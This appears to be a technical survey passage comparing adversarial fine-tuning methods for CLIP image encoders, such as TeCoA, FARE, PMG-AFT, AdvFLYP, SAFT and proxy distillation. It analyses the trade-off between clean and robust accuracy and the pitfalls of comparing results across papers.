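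The first logarithm rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second picking the right image for each text. This is the InfoNCE loss with a caption in place of SimCLR's second view. A positive pair therefore shares whatever the caption describes. If captions often mention colour, an encoder that ignores colour will match images and texts less well, so CLIP's loss favours keeping features that SimCLR's augmentations remove.

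Suppose a zero-shot classifier gives a photograph a similarity of 0.28 to "This is a photo of a cat" and 0.24 to "This is a photo of a dog". An attacker can change the prediction by reducing the difference between the two similarities by just over 0.04.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested the version of CLIP that uses a ViT-B/32 vision transformer and measured an average clean accuracy of 62.03% over 14 datasets. Accuracy ranged from 15.26% on Country211 to 96.41% on STL-10. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the average fell to 0.05%. The results below are for this version of CLIP unless stated otherwise.

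Zero-shot accuracy is a stricter test of a fine-tuned image encoder than linear-probe accuracy. If fine-tuning rotated all the image representations together, a newly trained probe would recover the original accuracy, but the representations would no longer match the text vectors. A drop in zero-shot accuracy can therefore mean that the image encoder has lost information or only that its representations are no longer aligned with the text encoder's.

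### The earlier fine-tuning methods

Repeating CLIP's training with adversarial images would take a lot of compute, so most researchers fine-tune the image encoder of the pretrained model instead. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) does this by applying standard adversarial training to the zero-shot classifier. It minimizes the cross-entropy $L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x+\delta),y)$, where $p_\theta$ denotes the class probabilities that CLIP computes from the similarities between the image and the class descriptions. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ so that the image $x$ matches a wrong description, and the encoder learns to match it to the right one.

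FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no labels. Its loss for an image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original encoder, which stays frozen. Like DeACL, FARE uses an ordinary encoder's representations as targets. The attacker could also choose $\delta = 0$, so the loss is never smaller than the squared distance between the new and the original representation of the clean image. A low loss therefore keeps the encoder close to CLIP on clean training images. TeCoA's loss gives no such guarantee, because it can be low for any encoder that separates the classes in the training set.

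PMG-AFT, a 2024 method by Sibo Wang and colleagues, adds guidance from the original model to TeCoA's loss. Leaving out the weights of the terms, it minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big),$$

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The middle term keeps the predictions close to the original CLIP's, and the last keeps the predictions for attacked and clean images close to each other, much as TRADES does.

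Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with each method and tested the results on their 14 datasets.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 | – |
| FARE | 59.45 | 20.97 | 2.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 | 7.8 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 10.7 |

PMG-AFT had higher clean accuracy and robustness than TeCoA, so some of TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy was unnecessary. FARE kept much more clean accuracy than either, but was at least 11 points less robust.

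The losses varied widely between tasks. TeCoA lost 28 points on Food101, a collection of dishes, and 18 on Stanford Cars, but only about five each on STL-10, Caltech101 and Oxford Pets. ImageNet, the source of the fine-tuning images, contains many dog breeds and everyday objects but far fewer prepared dishes or car models. This suggests that the encoder lost some of its knowledge of things that those images rarely show.

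### Separating lost generality from the cost of invariance

Fine-tuning on one labelled dataset can reduce accuracy on others, even without adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, for example, does not penalise an encoder for confusing two dishes that are not among the 1,000 classes. Training also pulls every image of a class towards a single short description, which can discard details that other tasks need.

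A control encoder helps separate this loss of generality from the effect of the attacks. Researchers fine-tune one copy of CLIP with attacks and another, the control, on the same images without them. The drop in accuracy from the original CLIP to the control measures the loss of generality, and any further drop from the control to the robust encoder measures the effect of the attacks.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, give results for both kinds of copy after fine-tuning on two datasets. They fine-tuned for ten epochs on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images, and for one epoch on the full ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million, so the encoders processed a roughly similar number of images in each case. The table gives average clean accuracy on 15 other datasets.

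| Fine-tuning | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks (%) | 52.72 | 62.54 |
| TeCoA (%) | 43.08 | 53.58 |
| Difference (points) | 9.6 | 9.0 |

Clean accuracy was about ten points lower with TinyImageNet, whether or not the training included attacks. Including attacks in training lowered clean accuracy by about nine points with either dataset. The two losses therefore seem nearly additive, although the two sets of test data differ by one dataset and TinyImageNet's images have a lower resolution.

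The nine-point loss in clean accuracy is specific to TeCoA's training method, and other methods lose less. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with FARE on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 58.29%, 4.7 points higher than with TeCoA. Robust accuracy under PGD was almost the same, at 30.86% for FARE and 31.29% for TeCoA. FARE therefore avoided about half of TeCoA's clean accuracy loss relative to the control in this experiment.

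*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) also includes ordinary CLIP, so the loss from fine-tuning without attacks can be separated from the further loss with TeCoA. Average clean accuracy fell from 59.88% to 54.76% after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet without attacks, and to 46.99% with TeCoA. Fine-tuning without attacks thus accounts for 5.1 of the 12.9 points lost. The average includes TinyImageNet itself, where fine-tuning without attacks raised accuracy, so it slightly understates the loss on new tasks.

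Fine-tuning without attacks reduced accuracy much less when the data was broader. As controls, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP this way on 100,000 ImageNet images and, separately, on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web. Average accuracy on the 14 datasets fell to 60.46% with ImageNet but stayed at 62.14% with the web data. On Food101, the ImageNet control lost about six points, while TeCoA lost 28. The controls used fewer images and a lower learning rate than TeCoA, so they may understate how much the encoder forgets during longer training.

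No control removes this problem completely. Attacks raise the training loss, which can push the weights further from their original values, and this may make the encoder forget more. Some of the extra drop in accuracy under adversarial training may therefore also come from lost generality.

### Fine-tuning on captioned web images

If narrow labelled data are part of the problem, robust fine-tuning should work better on data like CLIP's training data. Xing and colleagues tested this with AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP on one million image-text pairs from the public web dataset LAION-400M. For each batch, the attack perturbs all the images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss. Training then updates the image encoder to lower the same loss on the attacked images, while the text encoder stays frozen.

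Web captions are often inaccurate, and an attack on a badly matched pair can distort the image's representation. Xing and colleagues therefore tried two penalties. One compares predictions, as in PMG-AFT. The other is based on the distance from the attacked image's representation to the clean image's representation, and to the one the original CLIP gives the attacked image.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
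|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| With the penalty on predictions | 53.86 | 37.40 |
| With the penalty on representations | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| With both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 |

With only the penalty on representations, the encoder lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy relative to ordinary CLIP. TeCoA lost 10.7 points and was less robust, so more than half of its loss was not needed for its robustness. A trade-off remained, since adding the penalty on predictions raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7.

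The contrastive loss alone does not explain the improvement. When Xing and colleagues used it on ImageNet with the usual class descriptions, clean accuracy was 51.66% and robust accuracy 31.23%, almost the same as TeCoA's. They also captioned every ImageNet image with a vision-language model, then fine-tuned CLIP on these captions with the contrastive loss and both penalties. Robust accuracy rose to 36.93%, 0.8 points below the version trained on web images. Most of AdvFLYP's robustness advantage over PMG-AFT therefore seems to come from the captions and the penalties, not the web images. This comparison covers only robust accuracy, so the web images might still matter more for clean accuracy.

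Researchers should keep the fine-tuning dataset out of the average because results on it can hide a loss of accuracy on other images. PMG-AFT raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, from 59.75% to 61.74%. But its average fell from 41.89% to 32.66% on four other datasets that share ImageNet's classes but contain different kinds of pictures, such as paintings, sketches and objects in unusual positions. AdvFLYP with both penalties lost 7.3 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on the other four.

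Xing and colleagues' runs with 100,000 web pairs give the best evidence of an accuracy loss that narrow data can't explain. Average accuracy was 62.14% in the run without attacks and 53.66% in the run with attacks and both penalties, a difference of 8.5 points on the same kind and amount of data. The runs may differ in other settings, but the loss is far too large to come from web data alone, which caused no loss in the control.

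AdvFLYP also improved with more data. When Xing and colleagues increased the training set from 100,000 pairs to one million, clean accuracy rose from 53.66% to 55.84% and robust accuracy from 31.79% to 37.74%. These gains are consistent with limited data causing part of the accuracy loss.

Larger batches raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, possibly because the attack is less effective when it has to perturb more images jointly. Updating the text encoder as well as the image encoder lowered clean accuracy from 55.84% to 53.81% and robust accuracy from 37.74% to 33.89%.

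### Attacks on groups of classes

AdvFLYP changes the data and the loss, while Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, change the target of the attack. They found that encoders trained with the earlier methods were still easy to attack when the task was to recognise broader groups, such as equine animals instead of horses and zebras. Their method places the ImageNet classes in a tree and attacks several levels at once. The loss at level $l$ has the weight

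$$\omega_l = 1-\frac{l}{L+1},$$

where $l = 0$ stands for the individual classes and $L = 5$ for the broadest group. The weights therefore fall from 1 to 1/6. The method places the representations in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly away from the centre. General classes can lie near the centre and many specific ones near the edge.

With one class tree, the robust encoder averaged 62.14% clean accuracy over 15 datasets, compared with 64.90% for ordinary CLIP, 59.67% for FARE and 52.62% for TeCoA. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 42.72%, about five points above both FARE and TeCoA. With five different class trees, clean accuracy rose to 62.49%. These averages include ImageNet, on which the robust encoder beat ordinary CLIP. Without ImageNet, the one-tree encoder's average clean accuracy is 3.1 points below ordinary CLIP's, instead of 2.8.

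The remaining accuracy loss varies widely across the 15 datasets. Accuracy on Food101 fell from 83.84% to 70.31%, about a third of the total loss, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by half a percentage point.

The tree's contribution is less clear. AoS, a 2025 method that uses the attack's path to improve the adversarial examples, reached 61.70% clean and 42.18% robust accuracy in the same comparison. The hierarchical method is only about half a percentage point ahead on each measure.

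Dong and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional inputs to the transformer. With this approach, the clean accuracy of their method fell to 54.70% and its robust accuracy to 32.29%. Keeping the original weights is therefore not enough to preserve clean accuracy, since the additional inputs can still change every representation.

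### Attacks on several descriptions

In SAFT, Zhang and colleagues change the text that the attack uses. Most methods attack the match with one fixed description, "a photo of a dog". In a test on six animal classes, all such attacks lowered the similarity to the fixed description, but only 64.8% lowered it when a language model had written more detailed descriptions. SAFT therefore attacks the average similarity to several descriptions $t_1,\dots,t_M$ of the correct class, and trains the encoder to lower

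$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t_m)\big).$$

For each class it keeps the five generated descriptions closest to the class name, which removes many of the language model's mistakes.

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SAFT-M, one version of SAFT, reached 63.69% clean accuracy on 15 datasets and 31.67% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of a control model fine-tuned without attacks. This comparison can't show whether the attacks themselves reduced clean accuracy, because the control also lacked SAFT's richer descriptions and the additional loss terms that SAFT takes from an earlier method, TGA-ZSR. A fair control would keep both and leave out only the attacks.

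The benefit of richer descriptions is also uncertain. Average robust accuracy on four datasets ranged from 43.9% to 53.2% as the number of descriptions per class varied from one to ten, with no clear trend. It peaked at five descriptions, the number Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, but was only 45.4% with four and 48.6% with six. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, another version, SAFT-L, was 3.9 points more robust than TGA-ZSR under PGD but only 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

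### Robustness from another CLIP model

Fu and colleagues note that an attack designed for one version of CLIP often fails against a version with a different architecture. They therefore use an ordinary CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder as a proxy, or teacher, for a student with a ViT-B/32 encoder. The attack targets the student, which learns to match the teacher's predictions for the same attacked image. The teacher has had no adversarial training and only needs to resist attacks aimed at the student.

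On its own, this transfer gave 52.31% clean accuracy and 38.06% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Fu and colleagues therefore added a warm-up, with a learning rate 1,000 times lower, that trains the student's predictions for attacked images to match the teacher's predictions for clean ones. At the start of each epoch in the main stage, they also averaged the student's weights with the warm-up weights. These changes raised clean accuracy to 57.75%, 2.1 points below ordinary CLIP, but lowered robust accuracy to 35.16%.

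The clean accuracy is three points higher than that of the copy fine-tuned without attacks, but that copy had neither the stronger teacher nor the weight averaging. The robust accuracy is less convincing, since it fell from 35.16% to 11.43% under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues present the model's 42.48% accuracy under an attack using both the student's and the teacher's gradients as evidence of robustness, but attacking the student alone lowers accuracy further, so adding the teacher's gradients only weakened the attack.

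### The same encoder under different attacks

Each of these papers tests the same public version of ordinary CLIP, so its accuracy under attack indicates how strong each attack is. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, CLIP's accuracy under PGD was 0.77% in Xing and colleagues' tests, 10.56% in Dong and colleagues' and 42.18% in Fu and colleagues', even though Xing and Fu's teams used the same number of PGD steps. Robust accuracies from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the stated attack and budget match.

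Results for the robust encoders also differ between papers. FARE's average accuracy under AutoAttack is 20.97% in Xing and colleagues' comparison and 37.18% in Dong and colleagues', a gap too large to be easily explained by the slight differences in their test data. TGA-ZSR reached 28.89% in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 0.07% in Xing and colleagues', even though it withstood PGD there about as well as AdvFLYP did. The two teams fine-tuned it on different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss, so another team needs to confirm SAFT's robustness.

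Clean accuracies can differ between papers for reasons unrelated to training. On Caltech101, ordinary CLIP scored 86–87% in two of the papers and 19.42% in Fu and colleagues', which suggests that the test was set up differently. Drops from ordinary CLIP, measured within each paper, are therefore safer to compare than absolute accuracies.

### How the loss grows with the budget

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at four perturbation budgets and attacked each encoder at its training budget. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over their 15 datasets. Ordinary CLIP had 64.90% clean accuracy.

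| Budget | TeCoA | FARE | Hierarchical method | Clean accuracy lost by the hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 52.62 / 37.62 | 59.67 / 37.18 | 62.14 / 42.72 | 2.8 |
| 2/255 | 49.10 / 25.33 | 51.09 / 27.18 | 52.27 / 29.49 | 12.6 |
| 3/255 | 42.90 / 17.94 | 43.24 / 18.32 | 44.30 / 19.98 | 20.6 |
| 4/255 | 37.67 / 12.96 | 37.95 / 13.43 | 38.75 / 14.71 | 26.2 |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the hierarchical method is 9.5 points more accurate than TeCoA on clean images. At 4/255, its lead is only 1.1 points, and all three methods lose 26 or 27 points of clean accuracy. The better methods therefore avoid most of the loss at the smallest budget but very little at the largest. A loss of two or three points at 1/255 is a poor predictor of the loss at larger budgets.

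Training with a larger perturbation budget also improves robustness by less than it reduces clean accuracy. The hierarchical encoder trained at 1/255 kept 9.92% accuracy when Dong and colleagues attacked it with PGD at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised this to 19.04% but lowered clean accuracy from 62.14% to 38.75%, a loss of about 2.6 points for each point of robust accuracy gained.

The proxy method appears to lose much less clean accuracy than TeCoA. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary CLIP had 59.88% clean accuracy. The proxy method had 55.99% after training at 4/255 and 51.15% at 8/255, while TeCoA had 36.86% and 30.14%. But the proxy method's accuracy under PGD was only 17.76% at 4/255 and 5.73% at 8/255, and AutoAttack had already removed two-thirds of its measured robustness at 1/255. It may keep its clean accuracy at large budgets partly because it gains little robustness there.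 At 8/255, TeCoA lost almost 30 points of clean accuracy and had only 1.35% accuracy under attack.

### Larger models

Larger encoders were more accurate on both clean and attacked images. The next table gives Dong and colleagues' results for three versions of CLIP at 1/255, again listing clean accuracy before accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Image encoder | TeCoA | FARE | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
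| ResNet-50 | 42.12 / 27.13 | 48.53 / 27.83 | 49.87 / 31.98 |
| ViT-B/32 | 52.62 / 37.62 | 59.67 / 37.18 | 62.14 / 42.72 |
| ViT-L | 66.39 / 38.43 | 67.71 / 39.62 | 68.38 / 44.25 |

With ViT-L, the three methods are within two points of each other on clean images, so the choice of method affects clean accuracy less than it does with ViT-B/32. The comparison doesn't include results for ordinary CLIP with ViT-L or ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether larger models lose less clean accuracy or start from a higher level.

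Zhang and colleagues also tested a large model, ViT-L/14, after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. SAFT-L averaged 63.12% clean accuracy and 53.52% robust accuracy under PGD, an unusually small gap. On three of the 15 datasets, the two accuracies are identical to two decimal places, including 95.64% on STL-10. These matches are probably an error, so the robust average is unreliable.

### More data and training from scratch

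Xing and colleagues saw improvement with more web data, which suggests that one million pairs are not enough. CLIP was originally trained on more than 400 times as many. If every tenfold increase added 2.2 points of clean accuracy, as the step from 100,000 pairs to one million did, 400 million pairs would bring AdvFLYP to about 61.5%, close to ordinary CLIP's 62.03%. However, this estimate extrapolates a long way from a single step, and gains from more data usually shrink. It also applies only to a perturbation budget of 1/255.

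Training on attacked images from scratch, on web-scale data, would test this more directly. Such an encoder would have no earlier representation to damage, so forgetting could not explain a loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have trained image-text encoders adversarially from scratch, but that this takes a lot of computation. Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, so even a two-step attack roughly triples the work.

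Measuring the loss in accuracy would require training two matched encoders from scratch on the same image-text pairs from the web, one with ordinary training and one with robust training. The fine-tuning experiments cannot replace this comparison because every robust encoder in them starts from weights that ordinary training produced.
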